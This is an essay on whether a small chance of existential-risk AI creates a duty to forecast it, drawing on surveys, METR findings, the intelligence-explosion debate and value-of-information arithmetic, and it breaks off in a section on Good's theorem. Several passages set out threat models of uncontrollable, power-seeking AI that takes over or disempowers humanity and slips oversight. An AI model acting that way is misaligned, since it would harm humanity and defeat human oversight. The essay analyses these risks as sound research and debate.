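# Does a Small Chance of Dangerous AI Create a Duty to Forecast Its Arrival?

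## What exactly is being claimed?

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that if machines able to threaten human existence might appear within a few decades, that possibility alone obliges us to study them and to estimate when they will arrive. This claim belongs to applied ethics and draws heavily on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Critics reply that tiny probabilities of disaster should not guide decisions, that nobody can reliably predict when such machines will arrive, or that the people doing this research would do more good working on something else.

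Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI may arrive within the next 15 to 30 years.
2. If it arrives, it may cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An existential catastrophe would be an immense loss.
4. Forecasting could improve our response, at modest cost.
5. We ought to take cheap steps against immense losses, even when those losses are improbable.
6. So we ought to study advanced AI and forecast its arrival.

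The list is a composite, since people who make the argument usually do so in a sentence or two. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that numbering the premises lets a reader see what an opponent has to deny and what that denial commits them to. The method worked only partly for him. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answers 26 commentaries on that article and counts seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom engaged with his premises in detail.

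Another philosopher, Richard Y Chappell, has published an argument close to the six steps. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) starts by claiming that superintelligent AI is a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of that size. A commenter, fergusq, rejected the 1% figure, arguing that the starting probability for any single decade is far lower and that there is little evidence to raise it. The commenter also argued that even a 1% chance would not settle the matter, because companies, universities and governments already attend to AI risk and because nobody can usefully research a technology that does not exist. These objections apply to the first and fourth premises of the six-step version.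 Chappell replied to the first objection that saying something has a credible chance of happening is different from saying it will happen. On the second, he said he did not know enough about safety research to comment.

### The terms

In this debate, "digital entities" and "advanced AI" both mean AI systems, or other minds run on computers, that can act in the world on a scale that could threaten humanity. Those other minds include emulated brains, which are simulations close enough to behave roughly as the original brains do. Chalmers bases his main argument for human-level AI on brain emulation.

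The definition concerns what a system can do, so the system need not be conscious. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, arguing that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not a mind produced them. The system also need not be superintelligent, which for Chalmers means as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Someone can therefore doubt that machines will ever become superintelligent without denying the first premise.

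An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second half of this definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early paper *Existential Risks* describes terminal risks as those that leave their targets "either annihilated or irreversibly crippled". Scholars disagree about how broad the definition should be. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) report that most scholars include extinction but few include only that, and some add the worldwide collapse of civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. A broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept, because more outcomes qualify, but makes the third harder to accept, because a civilisation that collapses might recover. The choice of definition can matter a great deal for nuclear war, which Vold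 and Harris call a clear global catastrophic risk, though they report that experts think it relatively unlikely to cause extinction.

The word "may" in the second premise also needs care. Vold and Harris reconstruct the best-known case for that premise as follows. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and we may be unable to control it. A system's capability does not determine its goals, so the uncontrollable system could have goals that clash with human values. Almost any goal gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate aims, some of them hostile to human interests. Vold and Harris conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, but they explicitly decline to attach a probability. A reader could accept all of this and still put the chance at one in a billion. The six-step argument needs more than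 mere possibility, because its fifth premise concerns improbable losses but does not specify how improbable they may be. Vold and Harris do think it important to separate plausible extreme scenarios from science fiction even when the probability is extremely low, which is a modest version of the argument's conclusion.

The window of 15 to 30 years is best read as a planning horizon. It leaves time to prepare something, but people now at work would have to do the preparing. Writers on the subject use different windows. Chappell uses five and ten years. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving in the following 20 years, or at least 1% if one wanted a figure that would stand up to much more doubt. He later wrote on his blog, Cold Takes,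 that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress had a more than 10% chance of arriving within about 15 years. Chalmers's famous 1% covers a century. Spread evenly, it would give only 0.3% for the next 30 years, so anyone who applies his 1% to the shorter window is claiming more than he did.

### Three probabilities

Three different probabilities are often confused. The arrival probability is the chance that digital entities of this kind exist by a given date. The catastrophe probability is the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe, either overall or given that they arrive. The difference-making probability is the chance that a particular act, such as funding a forecasting team, changes whether the catastrophe happens.

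We can use expected value to make decisions based on these chances. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this decade, and failure would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives. If an inspection has a 50% chance of catching the fault in time, its expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5 lives. Most people would order the inspection even though there is a 99.5% chance that it saves nobody.

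For AI the multiplication has one more factor:

difference-making probability = chance of arrival × chance of catastrophe if it arrives × chance that the act averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of arrival within the window, a 5% chance of catastrophe on arrival, and a one in 10,000 chance that a forecasting programme averts it. The chance of both arrival and catastrophe is then 0.5%, and the chance that the programme averts a catastrophe is one in two million. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is still an expected 4,000 lives saved, ignoring for now the chance that forecasting makes things worse.

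The same case can look ordinary or outlandish, depending on which probability a speaker quotes. A 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives is the kind of risk that insurers handle every day, but a one-in-two-million chance that one person's work matters begins to resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to oblige us to do something absurd. Anyone who objects to acting on tiny probabilities has to specify which probability they mean, and most current estimates of the chance of arrival are not tiny.

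Both 1% figures above are probabilities of arrival, not of extinction. Chalmers's is the chance of a singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, which he thinks might end the human race or might cure all known diseases and end poverty. Chappell's is the chance of developing a technology that we cannot be confident of surviving.

### Forecasting, preventing, and what a forecast is

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants "urgent further investigation and precautionary measures". These are two conclusions, and acting on the second requires far greater sacrifices. Forecasting takes salaries and some computing. Preventing advanced AI, or delaying it by much, would mean forgoing whatever good it might do and restraining people who want to build it. A person can accept a duty to forecast while rejecting every proposed ban, just as a city can owe its residents a flood survey before anyone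 has shown that it owes them a flood barrier. Fergusq's objection that nobody can research a technology that does not exist is also weaker against forecasting than against designing safeguards for an unknown machine, because forecasts are ordinarily about things that do not exist yet.

Even the weaker duty depends on the fourth premise, that forecasting could improve our response. A forecast could do so only if it could change what someone does. Anyone who defends a duty to forecast must therefore accept that some possible response is worth timing well, even if they leave open what it is.

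"Forecast" can mean several things, the simplest of which is a date. Chalmers lists some early examples. The statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, though he later dropped that estimate. An advantage of forecasting a date is that it can be proved wrong, as both of these were.

A probability curve gives the chance of arrival by each successive year. Chalmers gave two rough points on such a curve in 2010, when he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him but that the chance of it before 2100 was over one-half. Someone with a curve must also decide which part of it to act on. The forum post *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* favours the year by which the chance reaches 10%. It borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that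 if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it now does about AI. Curves are hard to check. In the discussion under Chappell's post, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a decade without superintelligence would refute neither the person who had said 2% nor the person who had said 60%. That is true of any single forecast, but a forecaster who makes many can be judged on their record.

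The third kind of forecast is a list of warning signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of forecasting questions, chosen for how informative their answers would be, and tried the technique on the debate over AI risk. People can use such a list to learn what to watch for, and roughly how far to change their minds when they see it, even if it gives no date for the main event. The argument requires only that some kind of forecast would help, so the poor record of predicted dates is not enough to refute the fourth premise.

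### Where the argument comes from

The worry about runaway machine intelligence goes back at least to Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to them how to control it. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops before this proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

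Good saw the control problem but drew almost the opposite practical lesson from the one at issue here, as he wanted the machine built soon. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on the machine's "early construction".

The argument that a small chance creates an obligation to think comes from Chalmers. In 2010 he wrote that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, we would do well to consider what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome. Two of his commentators thought this was a poor use of attention. The AI researcher Drew McDermott considered environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett nominated our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He wrote that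 even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century makes it "pretty clearly a good idea" to have a hundred or more people already working seriously on the question, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

Chalmers's reply succeeds largely because the number is so small. At a generous $200,000 a year each, a hundred people cost $20 million a year, and it is hard to believe that the environment would suffer without them. But he defended only the researchers, and Dennett's complaint was about public attention. *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Dennett, 2015) repeats that complaint, arguing that alarms about superintelligence distract from the nearer danger of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". A hundred researchers might not cause that distraction by themselves, but they might if a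 worldwide alarm accompanied their work.

In a 2019 conversation with Dennett, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers said that superintelligence was not going to happen in twenty years or fifty, but that we had to think and worry about it anyway. His case required only that superintelligence arrive eventually. The six-step argument assumes more about timing, so evidence about timing could more easily undermine it.

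Chalmers also conceded that all this thinking might not improve the outcome, but argued that we cannot make a reasoned judgement about that "without doing a good bit of thinking first". Defenders of the fourth premise therefore need to show only a fair chance that a first, low-effort round of forecasting would reveal whether a second is worth doing, rather than prove beforehand that forecasting will help.

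Taken alone, though, the remark would justify a first round of thinking about anything. Bouchard raised the example of Hinduism, which has over a billion adherents and, if true, enormous stakes, and asked whether we must give that a 1% chance too. David Mathers, another participant, answered that supernatural claims conflict with a scientific picture of the world while near-term advanced AI does not, and that some of the world's largest and most innovative companies say or hint that they are building it. His answer relies on evidence about the arrival of advanced AI, and some such evidence is needed before hiring Chalmers's hundred people.

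## How likely is it, and how soon?

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered a survey about how fast AI would advance and how it would affect the world. The results appeared two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who believe the survey is the largest of AI researchers so far.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would become feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with the probability of reaching that point by then. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers to estimate their probability for any year, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, though many individual curves reach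 50% decades earlier or later. In the 2022 survey, the average had reached 50% in 2060, so the date moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Only 15% of the people the team contacted took part, which would bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to respond. The team paid participants, told them little about the subject beforehand, and found no sign of a large bias. Fewer than 8% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the sample. But most of the answers probably came from people who know the technology well and had not thought much about its future.

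The wording of the questions made a large difference. Half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. A separate group estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, and their average reached 50% only in 2116, almost 70 years after the date for tasks. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap.

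Neither milestone quite matches the first premise, because a system could threaten humanity without being able to wire a house, one of the tasks in the survey. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of merely human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, and argue that competition with them could end badly for us. For the six-step argument, then, the survey's dates are if anything too late.

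### What 2026 adds

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a measure narrower than general intelligence, the "time horizon". This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If the horizon kept doubling every four months from March 2025, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about eleven doublings,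 in late 2028. But this only extends a trend, and most of the tasks involve software.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) about as soon. He gave it two to three years in an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, and he uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. Hassabis has a commercial interest in sounding confident.

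People without that interest give later dates, though not much later. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would come by 2040. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus, where volunteers make forecasts, fell from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and found that all of them had moved towards earlier dates. They warn that all these methods have serious limitations, and that people with the same training reach very different conclusions from the same data. However, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts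 against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had underestimated it.

Most people who publish estimates now think advanced AI is likely to arrive within 15 to 30 years, so the phrase "a small chance" is out of date as a description of its arrival.

The best current reason for doubt is that AI is improving fastest at tasks where a computer can check the results. AI companies have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's tests of judgement support that warning. Its researchers had models design new evaluations and found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than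 people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If models are this uneven, the ability to complete long software tasks is weak evidence that a model could run a company, let alone overthrow a government.

This is a good argument against 2028 but a much weaker one against 2041 or 2056, because the gap would have to survive another 15 to 30 years of work by people trying to close it. A sceptic about the longer window needs a reason to think present methods will stall. Cappelen and colleagues mention two that others have proposed: planning may require a fundamentally new design, and developers may run out of human-written data and find machine-written data a poor substitute. They consider both more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, but the first premise is about the next few decades.

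Someone persuaded by these doubts might prefer the survey's later curve, for occupations, which gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Even on this reading, the most sceptical one of the survey, the chance of arrival within 30 years (by 2056) is about 20%, assuming a straight line between those two points.

### How likely is catastrophe?

Estimates of catastrophe are much further apart, partly because the people who gave them were answering different questions.

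| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 general experts on existential risk | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers in the large survey | 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% |
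| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The 5% from the large survey is the estimated chance of catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence arrives. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

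Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Among those asked about future AI advances in general, 47% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked only about catastrophes that follow from losing control of AI. Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

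These answers also don't fit well with the usual story of how the catastrophe would happen, which depends on AI systems seeking power as a means to their other goals. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one whose median rating fell below an even chance. Respondents may have had other routes to disaster in mind, such as misuse, or they may have reasoned that an improbable trait can still account for a 5% risk.

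The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether debate would bring superforecasters and specialists closer to agreement. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts. After months of debate the groups had hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI.

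It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The AI experts know the subject better, but there were few of them, and the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The debate also ended before ChatGPT was released, so neither group had seen most of the evidence now available. People also have trouble putting numbers on tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that when Karger's team asked college graduates about the same risk in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. The graduates gave much lower figures when the question included examples of improbable events.

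The highest figures come from people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers surveyed them that February, and the 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave estimates from 5% to 95%. The question covered catastrophe from any cause and counted permanent disempowerment as well as death. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The respondents had also chosen to work on existential risk, which people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to do. Several readers of the results objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views.

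This kind of selection makes a high average unsurprising, but it does not show that the average is wrong. Grace and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern within their sample, where people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. The survey cannot show whether thinking about the risk makes people worry or worrying makes them think about it more.

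Newer surveys suggest that the worry has spread, though they cover related rather than identical questions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more, a threshold far below existential catastrophe. A third expected AI to be irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

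### Is an intelligence explosion likely?

Many of the higher estimates depend on Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design better and better machines. People have time to notice that something is wrong if capabilities rise slowly, but with a thousandfold rise in a year, they may be unable to recover from the first serious mistake.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad thinks that a claim this large needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom supply too little. Chalmers's argument assumes that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent design, generation after generation. Thorstad replies that good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, doubling the density of computer chips at the old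 rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A self-improving system would also run into physical limits on energy and hardware, and into bottlenecks, because the slowest step in a process limits the whole. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance.

The dispute is about whether each round of improvement leads to a larger one or a smaller one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round adds 10 points of capability and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total is 10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on, which never exceeds 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 50 points, so the explosion dies out. If each round instead adds 20% more than the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the cycle limits it.

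Thorstad wrote before anyone could observe the cycle. In October 2026 METR studied it inside the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

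In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assesses how much the findings should change people's views. He divides the cycle into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful work. The third also looks somewhat stronger, which counts against Thorstad's point about ideas becoming harder to find. He has barely changed his view of the second link. Progress doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, so the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks is wrong, but a shortage could still come later. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and that an explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable".

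The researchers in the large survey were similarly divided. The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

If Thorstad is right, the second premise can no longer rely on the fastest route to catastrophe, but it does not fail, because the millions of human-level systems that Cappelen and colleagues describe could still be dangerous without an intelligence explosion.

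### Digital minds

There is a separate forecast for computers with experiences of their own, which the phrase "digital entities" might suggest. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

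In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that one will have been created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning, the technique behind present AI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a 50% chance by 2050.

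These numbers should not be used to estimate the danger, which depends on what a system can do. Most respondents (89%) thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI, so by this forecast the danger, if there is one, may well come before any AI has experiences. Separately, digital minds matter morally because people might mistreat them on a huge scale.

### Multiplying the estimates

Cappelen and colleagues give an example of how the chance that powerful AI arrives combines with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. To keep the overall risk at 5% or below, we must be at least 75% confident that, in the remaining 20% of cases, the machines' goals will be harmless or we will catch the harmful ones, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

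They also break the calculation into four layers of protection: scientific barriers, a ban, harmless goals and effective oversight. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Disagreement about each layer therefore leads to much larger disagreement about the total. The result also depends on how many layers are listed, since six layers at 50% each would lower the risk to 1.6%. The method is therefore more useful for exposing assumptions than for estimating the risk.

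The surveys allow a simpler calculation for the 30 years to 2056:

| Estimate | Arrival by 2056 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.4% | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 3%, or about 1 in 33 |
| High | 95% | 25% | 24%, or about 1 in 4 |

The low estimate combines the survey's curve for occupations with the superforecasters' figure for extinction. The middle estimate combines the survey's curve for tasks with the 5% given by the researchers surveyed. That curve passes 50% nine years before the window closes. The high estimate takes its 25% from the summit. The latest date anyone there gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2045, so 95% by 2056 is a reasonable guess at what attendees believe.

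All three figures are rough. The superforecasters and the summit attendees estimated an overall chance by 2100, which is lower than the chance given arrival unless arrival by then is certain. If the superforecasters thought arrival by 2100 was only 50% likely, their 0.4% overall chance implies a 0.8% chance given arrival. The summit's 25% also includes catastrophes unrelated to AI, which biases it upward. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, though the correlation was weak, so the product of a group's two medians may not equal the median of its members' own products.

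The high estimate is about 300 times the low one. Disagreement about arrival accounts for a factor of about five, and disagreement about what happens afterwards for a factor of about sixty. Most of that gap would remain even with a perfect forecast of the arrival date, so a forecasting programme meant to measure the danger would also have to study what advanced AI is likely to do.

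## Why would a small chance call for forecasting first?

The chance that advanced AI arrives by 2056 and causes a catastrophe could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 4, depending on whose estimates one multiplies. An expensive defence looks wasteful at the low end of that range and sensible at the high end. One response is to spend a little on narrowing the range before deciding whether to spend a lot on defence. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better one can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now.

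### The threshold for acting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence costs 10 and averts a loss of 500 if the threat is real. Preparing costs 10 either way. Doing nothing costs 500 if the threat is real and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 500 times the probability of the threat. The two options are equally good when that probability is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. In general:

action threshold = cost of preparing ÷ loss averted

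Farmers can use the same rule with weather forecasts. If $100 of covers would save a $5,000 crop from frost, the covers are worth using whenever the chance of frost is above 2%.

Suppose the threat has a 1% chance of being real. Someone who must choose now should do nothing, because doing nothing has an expected cost of 5 and preparing would cost 10.

Suppose instead that a forecaster can study the threat first, and raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where the threat is real and 10% of the cases where it is not. Out of 100,000 cases, 1,000 threats are real, and 900 of them set off an alarm. The other 99,000 are not real, but 9,900 of them also set off an alarm. An alarm is therefore correct 900 times out of 10,800, or 8.3% of the time. That is above the 2% threshold, so one should prepare after an alarm. If there is no alarm, the probability that the threat is real falls to about 0.1%, so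 one should do nothing.

The table gives the expected cost of each option, counting how often each signal occurs.

| Signal | Prepare | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (10.8% of cases) | 1.08 | 4.50 |
| No alarm (89.2% of cases) | 8.92 | 0.50 |
| Total | 10.00 | 5.00 |

Without the forecast, one has to pick the same column for every row, and the better column costs 5. The forecast lets one pick the cheaper option in each row, which lowers the total to 1.08 + 0.50 = 1.58. That saves 3.42, so the forecast is worth buying at any lower price. A perfect forecast would be worth 4.9, because one would pay the 10 only in the 1% of cases where the threat is real. This rough forecast provides about 70% of that value, even though eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

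So a person can be right not to prepare for an improbable threat and still have good reason to pay for a forecast of it. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, that forecasting could improve our response at modest cost. It also explains why Chalmers could use a 1% chance to justify hiring researchers without using it to justify anything more drastic.

### When a forecast is worth nothing

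The same forecast is worth nothing to someone who starts from a probability of 0.01%. An alarm would raise that only to 0.09%, so they would not prepare whether or not they heard one. If the forecaster cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, an alarm would again raise the probability to 8.3%, and the forecast would be worth about 0.034. At this starting probability, an alarm justifies preparing only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.44%.

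A lower starting probability also reduces the most a forecast can be worth. At a probability of 0.01%, even perfect knowledge is worth only 0.049, a hundredth of its value at 1%. The forecast therefore has to be both more accurate and cheaper to be worth making.

A forecast can also be useless because the danger is already too likely. This table applies the original forecast, with its 90% and 10% rates, to several starting probabilities. The second, fourth and fifth are the low, middle and high estimates for 2056 given earlier.

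| Before the forecast | After an alarm | After no alarm | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.009% | 0 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 3.42 |
| 3% | 22% | 0.3% | 7.26 |
| 24% | 74% | 3.4% | 0 |

If the chance of dangerous AI is 3%, one should prepare even without a forecast, and a forecast is useful because it can show when to stop. At 24%, one should prepare even if a forecaster raises no alarm, because the remaining 3.4% chance is still above the threshold for preparing. Only a forecaster who missed fewer than about 6% of real threats could change that. Forecasts are most valuable to people whose estimates are close to the threshold, and a confident sceptic and a confident pessimist can both reasonably decline to pay for one.

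These results depend on the invented assumption that the loss would be 50 times the cost of a defence. The third premise, that an existential catastrophe would be an immense loss, suggests a much larger ratio. If the loss were a million times the cost, the threshold would be one in a million, and even the low estimate would be 800 times the threshold. It would then be right to start building the defence now, without waiting for a forecast.

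But some measures, such as halting AI development, would cost far more than a few research posts. If a halt cost 200 and averted the same loss of 500, its threshold would be 40%. One alarm would raise someone's estimate from 3% to 22%, which is too low to justify the halt. A second alarm, from a forecaster with the same record and independent errors, would raise it to about 72%, which is high enough. Forecasting first therefore makes most sense for expensive measures.

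### Earthquake warnings

Seismologists have faced the same problem in predicting earthquakes. Robert Matthews of Aston University, writing in the statistics magazine *Significance*, compares the task to diagnosing a disease. If a disease affects 1 person in 100, someone who tests positive is more likely to be healthy than ill unless the test's false-positive rate is below about 1%. Devastating earthquakes are rare even in Japan, so a useful warning sign would need a very low rate of false alarms. Matthews thinks researchers are unlikely to find such a sign.

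An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. In *Should We Try to Predict the Next Great U.S. Earthquake?*, Schulze, Brookshire and colleagues (1990) imagined a warning that would keep Los Angeles residents at home for 48 hours. They compared the lives it would save with the production the city would lose, including production lost to false warnings. For the programme to be worthwhile, a warning needed only a better than one-in-ten chance of being right. Using the US Geological Survey's estimates of how well prediction would work, they concluded that the benefits might well exceed the costs.

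Their arithmetic was sound, but the estimates of accuracy were optimistic. Much later, Matthews reported that the only reliable precursor anyone had found was the earthquake's first wave, which gives a few seconds' notice. Anyone who argues for AI forecasting from assumed rates of hits and false alarms, including the 90% and 10% above, could make the same mistake, because real forecasters may not be that accurate.

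Most earthquake researchers have stopped trying to predict individual earthquakes and instead estimate the probability of one in a region over a given period. People can't use these estimates to decide when to evacuate, but they can use them to decide which buildings to strengthen. Matthews mentions that an extremely violent earthquake in Chile in February 2010 killed fewer than 600 people, partly because the country had prepared, while a far weaker one in Haiti a few weeks earlier killed well over 100,000. Similarly, a rough probability that dangerous AI will arrive within several decades might justify general precautions, even if nobody can predict the year.

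### Good's theorem

In the worked example, the forecast could be useless but never harmful. Under certain conditions, this is true in general. The standard proof is in a 1967 note by I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you want to bet on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out its chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given everything you know. On one view of probability, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so why should you base your bet on the second?

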